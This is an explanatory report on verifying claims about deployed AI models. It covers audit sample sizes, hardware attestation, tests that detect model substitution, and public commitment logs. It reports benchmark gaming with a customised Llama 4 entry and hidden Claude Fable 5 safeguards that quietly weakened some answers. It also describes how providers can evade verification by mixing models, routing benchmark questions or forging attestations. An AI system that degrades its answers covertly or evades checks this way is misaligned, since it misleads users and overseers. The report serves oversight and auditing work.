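A proof of a model's test score applies to one data set, and the model may behave differently in use. Luck and colleagues showed that a certified model could exceed 99% accuracy on the audit set yet fall below 30% on new data from the same population. They found that six of nine published schemes were at least partly exposed to this problem.

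Their remedy depends on the order of events.

1. The bank commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a random sample of cases from the population she cares about. The sample must be independent of the model and of its training data.
3. The bank receives the sample, runs the committed model on it and proves the score.

If the bank passes, the auditor can sign the commitment together with the result.

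The order matters because the mathematics of sampling applies only if the sample had no influence on the model it measures. Once the bank has fixed its model, the share of fresh cases the model gets right will almost certainly be close to its true accuracy, provided there are enough cases. This holds however the bank trained the model and whatever it was trying to achieve, so the auditor does not need to inspect the training data or trust the bank's account of it.

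She can use each sample only once, because the bank sees every case in the third step and could adjust its next model to suit them. Public test sets have this problem from the start, since any developer can download them before committing. An auditor could reuse her questions if the provider never saw them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that used encrypted memory to hide the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers.

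The auditor should also draw her test cases at random. In the protocol by Liang and colleagues, she rightly picks the texts after the commitment, but if she picks them by hand, the score applies only to those texts.

A hostile auditor could pick cases she expects the model to get wrong. A scheme by Daniel Kang and others, one of the three that Luck and colleagues did not find exposed, partly protects the provider. The provider commits to its model, the customer commits to her test set, and both deposit money. The customer then reveals the test set. If the provider can't prove the accuracy it promised, it loses its deposit. Otherwise, the customer pays for the service. Both sides commit before seeing the other's choice, so neither can adapt to it.

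### How many cases the auditor needs

Let p be the model's true accuracy and p̂ its accuracy on n fresh cases. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that the two differ by e or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 × exp(−2ne²).

If the auditor wants this chance to be at most d, she needs

n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²).

For accuracy within 2 percentage points at 99% confidence, e is 0.02 and d is 0.01. The natural logarithm of 200 is about 5.3, and dividing it by 0.0008 gives about 6,600 cases.

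| Margin of error | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 740 | 1,060 |
| 2 points | 4,600 | 6,600 |
| 1 point | 18,400 | 26,500 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases, while greater confidence costs comparatively little.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it covers every possible accuracy, including 50%, where samples vary most. If the true accuracy is near 95%, the usual approximation gives a 2-point margin with only about 800 cases. An auditor on a tight budget could use a method that takes the measured accuracy into account. But Hoeffding's formula lets her fix the sample size in advance without assuming anything about the accuracy she is checking.

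For the gap between two groups' approval rates, the same inequality requires ln(2/d)/e² cases from each group. A 2-point margin at 99% confidence requires about 13,200 cases per group. A 1-point margin, which would suit the bank's 3-point claim better, requires about 53,000 per group.

The pass mark matters as much as the sample size. If the bank's model scores 95% with a margin of 2 points, the auditor can conclude only that its true accuracy is at least 93%. The model would have to score 97% to establish an accuracy of at least 95%. Luck and colleagues use a more lenient pass mark in their example so that an honest provider will rarely fail by chance. Under their rule, a bank that claims an error rate of at most 5% passes if its measured error is at most 7%, and a pass shows only that the true error is at most 9%. With 10,000 cases, the chance of wrongly passing or wrongly failing a model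 is below one in 1,000. A court should read "certified at 95%" on such a report as meaning that the model is at least 91% accurate.

The bank may also try more than once. Suppose it submits twenty bad models, and the auditor tests each on a fresh sample that gives a bad model up to a 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes could be as high as 18%. To keep that chance to at most 1%, the auditor needs to divide d by 20, which increases the sample from 6,600 to about 10,400 cases per model. She should also publish the failures, since a customer who sees only the certificate will not know how many attempts came before it.

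### Who collects and labels the cases

Someone other than the bank has to choose the cases and establish the right answers. Franzese and colleagues warn that this takes time and money, and that a dishonest auditor could slant the data.

For loans, the right answer is whether the borrower repaid, which the auditor may not know for a year or more. If she uses only loans that the bank made after it committed to the model, the bank can't have trained on them, but the model may be out of date before she has a result. She could get older records from a credit bureau or other lenders, provided the bank has never had them. But other lenders' customers may differ from the bank's, and nobody has repayment records for people whom every lender refused.

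People often have to judge a language model's answers. If an expert spends five minutes on each of 6,600 cases, the labelling takes 550 hours. FlashProve could prove 6,600 one-token answers in about 17 hours on a single GPU, so the human work may well be the larger expense.

Some tests don't need human graders. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes private tests built from research papers posted in the latest six months, across eight fields from biology to finance. The tasks include filling gaps in passages and predicting what comes next, so the answers come from the papers. To follow the rule that the developer commits first, an auditor would use only papers that appeared after the commitment. Such a test is easy to renew, but it is better suited to checking a claim that a model understands research than a claim that it gives safe medical advice.

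Even a well-chosen sample represents the population only at the time the auditor drew it. Suppose the bank's model makes correct predictions for 96% of salaried applicants and 86% of self-employed ones. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, its overall accuracy is 95%. If a change in the economy raises that share to four in ten, the accuracy falls to 92%, even though the bank has not changed the model's weights. The commitment would still match and every proof would still be valid, so only a new sample would reveal the drop in accuracy.

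## Running audits on hardware that attests to its software

An auditor who has paid experts to label thousands of test cases wants to reuse them, but she can't safely do so if the bank she is auditing has to see them to prove its model's score. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the bank can load its model and the auditor can load her test cases without either seeing the other's material. People who rely on the result then have to trust the chip's maker and whoever has custody of the machine.

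### How attestation works

Suppose the bank runs its loan model in a TEE. An auditor or applicant can check the software from a distance in five steps.

1. **Isolated start.** The processor starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, in a protected part of memory. It encrypts that memory with keys that the rest of the server never receives.
2. **Measurement.** As each piece of software loads, the hardware hashes it together with the previous result: m_new = H(m_old, software). The final value, called the *measurement*, depends on every piece and on the order in which they loaded.
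3. **Fresh keys.** The software inside creates a new pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
4. **Signature.** The chip signs the measurement, the new public key and a random number that the checker has sent. It uses a secret key that software cannot extract, and the manufacturer certifies that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. **Comparison.** The checker verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the published value for software that she, or someone she trusts, has examined. If they match, she encrypts her data with the new public key, so only that software can read it.

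The random number stops the bank from sending her an old statement from before it changed the software.

The measurement usually doesn't cover the model's weights, which the provider loads later. The software inside the TEE hashes the weights as they load, and the chip signs that hash in another statement. The checker relies on the chip to identify the software, and on the software to identify the weights. If a bug let the software report the hash of one model and run another, the measurement would still match. So somebody has to read the software's code, and the provider has to publish enough for outsiders to rebuild the software and get the same measurement.

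### An audit inside a TEE

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which an auditor first agrees with a regulator on a test program and a data set. A trusted execution environment (TEE) then starts and publishes an attestation that contains its public key. The provider checks the attestation and sends its encrypted weights, and the auditor does the same with her program and data.

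The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed compartment that keeps the model and the test program from interfering with the rest of the software. The test program outputs one overall result. The chip signs this result together with hashes of the model, the program and the data. The signed statement goes into a public log, and the TEE then shuts down.

Later, another TEE serves the model to customers. It fetches the audit result from the log, hashes the weights that the provider loads, and stops if the hash doesn't match that of the audited model. A customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, she can take the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

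Limiting the output to one result protects the provider from a malicious auditor. If the result is the number of correct answers out of 500, it has 501 possible values, so each audit can leak at most nine bits of information about the weights. But the public sees only a hash of the questions, so it has to trust the auditor and the regulator that the questions are good. For the bank, the program would also have to report both groups' approval rates.

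The owner of the machine also controls its network connection. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block communication, but a bank that ran the audit on its own server could read a bad score on its way to the log, disconnect the server and try again with another model. The log should therefore record the start of every audit, and the auditor should count an unfinished audit as a failure.

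### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's trusted execution environment (TEE), which cannot use a GPU. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit the available memory. The model received 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, XSum for summarizing documents, and ToxicChat for responses to messages that may provoke toxic language. It ran at 1.84 tokens per second. At that speed, writing 500 summaries of about 38 tokens each, a typical length, takes almost three hours.

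| | CPU with TEE | Same CPU type without TEE | GPU without TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price of the machine per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the CPU without a TEE ($2.61 / $0.12). The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 / $0.12).

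Little of the extra cost came from the protection. The model ran only about 10% slower inside the TEE than outside it. The price of the machine doubled because Nitro Enclaves needed a larger server to give the model the same four processor cores. The remaining factor of about 22 came from running a language model on a CPU.

The GPU ran the model at its normal 16-bit precision, which partly explains its higher accuracy. A provider that wants to serve the full model but can audit only a compressed one can first compress the model in a TEE, where the chip signs the hashes of both versions. Schnabl and colleagues say this lets the provider convince others that the audit of the compressed model is a valid approximation. However, the signature proves only that the small model came from the large one. The two can still behave differently, and their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points.

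### TEEs with GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times, but the overhead measured in 2026 was much lower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the speed of a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs when the protection was on and when it was off. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolated the virtual machine on the CPU, and Nvidia's confidential computing mode extended the protection to the GPUs. A remote checker receives a signed report from each company's hardware.

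| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, model with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |
| One GPU, standard serving software without fixes | 35–39% |

Calculations within the GPU run at nearly full speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that matrix multiplication on a newer chip, the B300, ran at 99.8% of its unprotected speed. Delays occur when commands or data pass between the CPU and a GPU, or between GPUs, because the hardware must encrypt them. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work on the older H100 that also identified transfers between CPU and GPU as an important source of overhead.

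Sending the GPU one command took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a simulation of a language model that sent about 181 commands at each step, protection made the step take 2.41 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, the ratio fell to 1.04. Better software can therefore avoid most of the 35–39% loss, but the extra slowdown from using several GPUs comes from the traffic between them and is harder to remove.

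Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of technology. They did not test whether the protection withstands attacks, and they did not time the start-up or the attestation. Still, a company could afford to attest to every answer it sells. The true overhead would have to be many times what they measured to approach that of a cryptographic proof, which Pogorelec puts at 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

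A TEE also runs the model's ordinary floating-point software, so rounding cannot make a genuine answer fail the check. The attestation can cover every step in producing a reply, including adding any hidden instructions and randomly choosing tokens, as long as those steps happen inside the TEE.

According to *The Serialized Bridge*, attestation reports for systems with several GPUs do not show customers which software manages the connections between the GPUs, or how the switches linking them are set to route traffic. Customers have to trust the operator on both, although encrypting the traffic should limit what a tampered switch could do.

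### What outsiders can check in real systems

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It is meant to keep those requests private, even from Apple, rather than to link answers to test results, but it relies on the same kind of attestation as an audit would.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public log that records measurements of all software running on the system's servers. Apple can add entries but cannot remove them without detection. A user's device sends a request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, and supplies a virtual version of a server that researchers can run on a Mac.

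A researcher can confirm that a published program matches its logged measurement, then search it for code that would leak users' data. Apple publishes only part of the source code, so she mostly has to work from compiled programs, which are harder to read. Phones may use software for up to 90 days before she can inspect it. But the logged measurement works like a commitment, so Apple cannot publish a cleaned-up version afterwards without her noticing.

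Users can't inspect Apple's servers from home. Apple says that it photographs the components in high resolution before it seals each server, and that an outside observer monitors the checks when servers reach the data centre. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), objected that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and certifies the servers. If it certified a server that reported false measurements, users' devices couldn't detect this.

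In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that, for components that could expose users' data, attestation depends on keys from at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest or hacked vendor should not be able to fake it. Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and changes to existing entries can be detected. The protections were to reach full strength gradually over a summer preview, so the first users had weaker protection.

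Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple wrote open-source software for the host, the part of the server outside the protected virtual machine. Outsiders can therefore inspect the layer that a dishonest operator could most easily change.

Other companies rely more on invited reviewers. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, examining the source code of one server, the design of the public log, and settings that should keep private data out of crash reports. Invited reviewers can read code that the public never sees, but everyone else has to rely on their report. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish all the software that serves its models in a protected product called Model Vault, according to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Independent auditors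 could then check that the software does not log or leak customers' data.

Anthropic's published design gives outsiders much less to check. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents early research in which most of the software that runs Claude handles only encrypted data. A small program called the loader decrypts prompts and weights and passes them to the AI chips. The loader accepts only programs signed by a server that ensures several engineers have reviewed the code. A separate keyserver releases the decryption keys only if the loader's attestation is satisfactory.

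A small loader is easier to examine than a whole serving system, but under this design Anthropic decides which software counts as trustworthy, and the announcement describes no public log like Apple's. Anthropic says it is exploring versions in which other parties validate the code and run their own keyservers. An independent keyserver would provide an outside check because it could withhold its keys from software it had not approved. For now, Anthropic relies on its computing suppliers for the physical security of the data centres, partly because not all AI chips fully support confidential computing. Anthropic's work in this area may be moving beyond research. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic acquired Opaque in October 2026 and that companies already use Opaque's confidential computing technology in production.

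### Trusting the chip and its keeper

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, a TEE's signature is evidence only if the chip works as its maker says and nobody has stolen its key. A dishonest manufacturer, or a thief with the manufacturer's certification key, could certify an ordinary program as a genuine chip, and that program could then sign whatever its owner wants.

The checker also depends on the chip's *firmware*, the low-level software that manages the protection. Google Cloud's release notes record a vulnerability in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026 and one affecting AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, in April. Attestations can include the firmware version, so a checker can reject machines that lack a fix, but this doesn't help with attestations signed before anyone knew of the flaw. A court examining an attestation from January 2026 would have to ask whether the bank could have exploited a weakness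 that became public a month later, and it could not rerun the attestation to find out. Proof systems have bugs too, but a court can run a corrected verifier on an old proof if the provider kept the file.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the weights easier to steal, because each TEE holds a copy and a thief has to break only one. A provider with valuable weights may well refuse. The bank has less to lose, since its decision trees are worth far less than a frontier model.

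The most serious difference is who has physical custody of the machine. Researchers with physical access have defeated several TEEs, and Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to stop such attacks. That position is reasonable for the usual customer, who rents a server in a guarded data centre and wants to keep her data from the operator's software and staff. The operator would risk its whole business by attacking its own chips to read one tenant's files.

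Attestation is much less reassuring when the provider owns the machine, because it is then supposed to constrain the person who holds the chip. A bank that owns its server, for example, can work on it in a locked room for months without having to hide this from a data centre operator, and can buy spare chips to practise on. If the bank extracted a signing key, it could sign a statement that the audited model had refused an applicant when another model had done so. Because the signature would be genuine, nothing in the statement would reveal the fraud.

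Apple's threat model includes a skilled attacker with physical access to a server. Apple hides users' identities from the systems that route their requests, so an attacker who controls one server can't steer a particular person's data to it. This protects users well against an intruder, but it would not stop a provider from lying about which model it runs, because such a provider wants to deceive customers in general rather than a particular person.

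The bank could make its attestations more credible by renting the server from a company with no stake in its lending. It could then get physical access to the chip only with that company's help or by breaking in. The applicant's software would also have to check that the chip belongs to the rental company, because an ordinary attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not whose building it is in. A public ledger of machines, like the one Apple keeps for Google's data centres, could make that check possible.

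How much of this is worthwhile depends on what the provider could gain. A small company that could save a few thousand dollars by serving a cheaper model is unlikely to pay hardware specialists to break a chip. A frontier developer that wanted to hide a dangerous model from regulators would have the money, the specialists and thousands of chips. The surprise inspections that Brundage and colleagues propose would be useful for checking such developers, because inspectors could look for machines that someone has opened.

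## Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Most customers receive neither a proof nor a hardware attestation with an answer, so they have to assume that they are using the system that was tested. Model cards, audit reports and legal disclosures all depend on this assumption. If it is wrong, even an accurate safety result describes a different system from the one the customer is using.

### How the link breaks without a lie

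A provider can change a model's behaviour without changing the product's name. Song lists common ways to save money on a model that customers reach only through an interface: compressing the weights, sending requests to a smaller model when demand is high, shortening the model's reasoning, dropping the early part of a long conversation, or reusing an answer to a similar question. Providers also edit hidden instructions and add safety filters. Much of this is ordinary engineering, and a company can do all of it while its model card still accurately describes the model it tested.

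Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an unusually detailed account of such changes. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions once, but a bug cleared it again at every turn. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Developers who used the same models without the tool saw no change. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and it had explained the first change in a message inside the product.

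At first, neither the staff's own use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only after the complaints, when it ran a broader set. An outside auditor's report on Claude Code from February would have been outdated by March, and the company could not have told the auditor how outdated it was.

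Bugs and careless settings also affect companies that run other developers' open-weight models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Some companies' versions were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference copy in their use of tools.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating, much like a chess player's. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The version developers could download was a different model. According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, many people noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than it did at other providers.

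LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena changed its policies and added the released version to its leaderboard, where it came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

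Meta told the press that it was trying many versions and had optimized this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had entered this one under a name ending in "Experimental". Meta had therefore disclosed the difference, though in words most readers would have overlooked. LMArena could compare the entered model with the released one because the released weights were public. Outsiders could not have made this comparison with a closed model.

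### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that made it answer certain requests less effectively without telling the user. Anthropic wanted to limit help with developing frontier language models, for example with designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. In the system card, it listed methods such as altering the prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the model's internal signals, and applying a small set of extra weights. It wrote that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company has since replaced this passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original.

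Researchers and developers objected within hours. The next day, a company spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff", as quoted in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). In a further statement, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had chosen hidden safeguards because visible ones take time to make robust, since users can probe them for weaknesses. It said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner, with few false alarms. Anthropic now visibly sends flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and recorded the change in the system card's log on 11 June.

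Critics learned of the safeguards from the system card and would have been unlikely to discover them by using the model. The safeguards affected 0.03% of traffic, so an auditor would need about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including even one affected request. She would then have to recognise that the answer had been deliberately weakened. She could concentrate on questions about AI development, but she would first need a reason to suspect this kind of interference.

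In *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the research organisation Forethought argues that the hidden safeguards plausibly worked against Anthropic's constitution for Claude without any change to the model's training. The constitution sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, and requires it to be open about any help it withholds. A company could use similar means to alter the answers given to one political party's members, or to one person, and later remove the change. Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, and to publish "system specs" that cover the whole system as well as the model. An employee who saw a violation would then know which promise had been broken and could report it. Customers would still have to take the pledge on trust, and Forethought expects third-party verification to follow eventually.

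### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Customers can check whether some services run the expected model using queries alone. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a copy of the model they ran themselves, then tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

Language models choose words partly at random, so two honest answers to one prompt will usually differ. The test therefore compares averages. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and calculates

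D = M(reference, reference) + M(service, service) − 2 × M(reference, service),

where M is the average number of matches between two answers from the sources named. Suppose two reference answers match at 6 positions on average, two service answers at 8, and one of each at 5. Then D = 6 + 8 − 10 = 4. If the service runs the reference model, all three averages are equal apart from chance, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D can become by chance, the tester draws many pairs of samples from the reference copy alone. Statisticians call D the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

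Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia passage. They collected ten answers per prompt from each source, each at most 50 tokens long. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected a swap between the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

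In the summer of 2024, a study tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering one of four Llama models. Eleven deviated from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's services failed every test, and one of them differed from the reference copy about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The services of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Percy Liang, a co-author, also co-founded Together, a conflict of interest the paper discloses. Each test cost at most $1.

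A failed test shows only that the answers differ. The cause could be compression, a watermark, a bug or another model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of well-known models, and warns that a pass does not certify a service either. The test flagged one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, among others. Although these models are closed, the testers could use OpenAI's official service as their reference.

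Customers who suspect the official provider have no such reference. They can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. An auditor could save 250 answers on the day she tests a closed model and repeat the prompts each month, without the provider's permission. This would reveal a change since the audit, but not a substitution made before she collected the first answers.

The bank's model is easier to check because its decision trees always give the same decision on the same application. If June's model decides 2% of applications differently from January's, an auditor who resubmits 150 random applications has a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. She has to disguise them, or the bank could send them to the old model.

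### When only some answers come from another model

A provider can also hide a substitution by mixing models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, repeated the test on Llama models with 70 billion weights, replacing some of the answers with those of a compressed, 8-bit version. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the test usually failed even when every answer came from the compressed version, a less favourable result than Gao and colleagues found.

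Mixing works so well because, by the formula, the expected value of D falls with the square of the share of answers that come from another model. If that share is 20%, only 4% of the signal under complete substitution remains. Random variation in D shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so the tester needs about 25 times as many, or 6,250 instead of 250. At 1% she would need around 2.5 million. Even that might cost only about $1,400, since the most expensive service that Gao and colleagues tested charged 14 cents for 250 answers. But the provider would probably notice 2.5 million requests that repeat 25 prompts. Harmless differences between chips and software would also hide so small a signal. Cai and colleagues note that genuine copies of the same model can differ considerably from one another.

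Other query-based tests also have weaknesses. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to recognise a compressed model by its writing did no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name reveals at most its family, and a hidden instruction can make it give another company's name. A provider can recognise the questions in a public benchmark and send only those to the promised model. The probabilities that a model assigned to each token are better evidence, but many services don't return them, and the tester needs a reference copy of the model to interpret them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a method for estimating the share of substituted answers when a provider mixes models, and tests it on 16 models from ten families.

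### Checks for people who hold the weights

Someone who has the weights can check individual answers much more closely. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which, after every 32 tokens the model writes, the provider records the 128 largest internal values from its last hidden layer in 258 bytes. A reply of 4,096 tokens needs about 33 kilobytes of records, compared with 141 megabytes for a Sable proof.

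The checker runs the prompt and the finished reply through her own copy of the model and compares her values with the provider's. Processing existing text is faster than generating it. To allow for rounding, she counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. She rejects the reply if more than 38 do, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

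In the tests, honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 mismatches. A different model produced at least 125, and even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer produced at least 67. Ong and colleagues therefore report no false alarms and no missed substitutions, but they tested only a few models and not the hardest cases. They expect a slightly retrained model or a minor change to the prompt to be much harder to detect.

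TOPLOC also cannot show that the promised model generated the text. A provider could generate a reply with a cheaper model, run the promised model on it once to get the internal values, and pass the check. This saves money because the promised model only has to process the text, not generate it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model partly on strangers' computers, used TOPLOC along with separate checks on how those computers chose their tokens. It checked batches at random, paid for valid ones and penalized invalid ones.

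Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of tokens directly. Many serving programs give each possible token a score,

score = model's preference + T × random number,

and pick the token with the highest score. The temperature, T, sets how much chance matters, and a seed determines all the random numbers. A checker with the same weights and seed can therefore recompute the scores and see which token should have won. The method, called Token-DiFR, measures how far the provider's token fell short of the winner. If the checker's best token scores 9.1 and the provider's scores 9.0, rounding could explain the difference. A shortfall of 3 is suspicious, and many small ones add up.

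With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's stored record of the conversation to 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and detected the 4-bit version within two tokens. But like TOPLOC, it does not check how the provider chose the tokens.

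These methods require somebody to decide which differences are acceptable. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that a widely used program caused deviations about as large as those from the 8-bit compression they were trying to detect. They left that program out of their main baseline, but a customer who only wants good answers might reasonably accept both the program and the compression.

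Customers of closed models can't use TOPLOC or DiFR because they don't have the weights. Song points out that they also lack the hidden instructions and usually the seed. A provider can still use the methods to catch its own mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a 2025 Anthropic bug that kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. An auditor who has the weights could also check answers for customers, if the provider shared the prompts and seeds and the customers agreed to let the auditor read their conversations.

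### One commitment for the card, the audit and the answer

At present, customers have to match documents to systems by product name. It would be better if the model card, the audit report and every answer carried the same commitment. A customer could then look up the commitment on her answer and find out which tests, if any, had been run on that exact system.

The commitment has to cover more than the weights. If Anthropic had proved each answer against a commitment to the weights alone while Fable 5's hidden safeguards were in place, steering vectors or extra weights would have changed the computation, and the proof would have failed. But if Anthropic had only altered the prompt, the proof could still have been valid, because the committed weights would have processed the altered prompt correctly. The commitment in Song's design therefore also covers the number formats, hidden instructions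 and rules for choosing tokens. It leaves out separate models, such as the classifiers that flagged requests to Fable. A provider could commit to each of them in the same way, but would also need to commit to the rule that decides which requests go to which model.

The provider could commit to each part separately, combine the commitments in a Merkle tree, and include the tree's root with the answer. If it changed only the hidden instructions, anyone could tell which part had changed without seeing the text. This would also ease the conflict Anthropic described between openness and robust safeguards. An auditor could read a filter and sign its commitment, while people who wanted to evade the filter would learn only that it existed.

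Each change would create a new entry in a public log that the provider can add to but not rewrite. The entry would give the date, the new root, the parts that changed and any audit that applied. Providers often introduce changes gradually, so several versions may be in use at once. In the Claude Code case, each change affected different users at different times, so the result looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. If every answer had carried an identifier, users and engineers could have sorted complaints by version and probably found the causes sooner.

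A provider could still attach the right commitment to an answer from the wrong system. Ruling that out requires proofs, attested hardware or random checks. But even without proof, a commitment is a specific claim about which system produced an answer. If a company knowingly attaches a false one, a court or regulator has clearer evidence of deception than a product name would provide.

### What should trigger a new audit

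Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, 84 days after the one for Fable 5. OpenAI published three cards for its GPT-6 models between early September and mid-November. Smaller changes are much more frequent. Anthropic's account of Claude Code describes six in 47 days, counting repairs but not the launch of a new model. Even a limited audit takes weeks, so an auditor who restarted after every change would never finish.

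The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. For example, the instruction that made Claude Code worse was two sentences long. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests for every change to the tool's hidden instructions, and will more gradually release changes that might make the model less capable. An auditor could add to this routine tests that the provider has not seen. Any new commitment would trigger an automatic check, and the auditor would decide what else to do based on the type of change.

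| What changed | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | Repeat the full tests and ask how the training changed |
| Compression or serving software | Compare the new version with the audited one, then test any area where they differ |
| Hidden instructions or amount of reasoning | Run automatic tests, including some the provider has not seen |
| Filters or routing | Test requests that the filter should catch and similar ones that it should leave alone |
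| Return to an audited version | Confirm that the old commitment applies again |

The bank's auditor can often compare a new model's decisions with those of the audited model instead of repeating the full audit. If the two disagree on 0.4% of applications, their accuracy can differ by at most 0.4 percentage points on the same population. If they disagree on no more than 0.4% within each group, the gap between the groups' approval rates can grow by at most 0.8 points. A gap of 2 points could then reach 2.8, which is still within the bank's promise of 3. The auditor needs fresh applications for this comparison, but she doesn't have to wait years to learn who repaid. If she finds no differences among 3,000 applications from a group, she can be 95% confident that the models disagree on less than about 0.1% of that group's applications.

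The auditor should always compare the new model with the last one she audited, not with the one it replaced. Ten updates that each change 0.4% of decisions could together change 4%, and a bank that reported only the latest step would never reach the threshold for another audit.

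## Which claims each instrument can settle

Even if the model in use is always one that an auditor has tested, the provider may have trained it on material it promised not to use, or may be running another, undisclosed model. The table shows which of six common claims each of the four instruments can settle.

| Claim | Model card | Disclosure law | Third-party audit | Verifiable computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
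| The model scored 95% on this test | States the score | Can punish some false scores | Settles it by repeating the test | Settles it for the committed model |
| This answer came from that model | Names the model | Adds little | Can check samples | Settles it |
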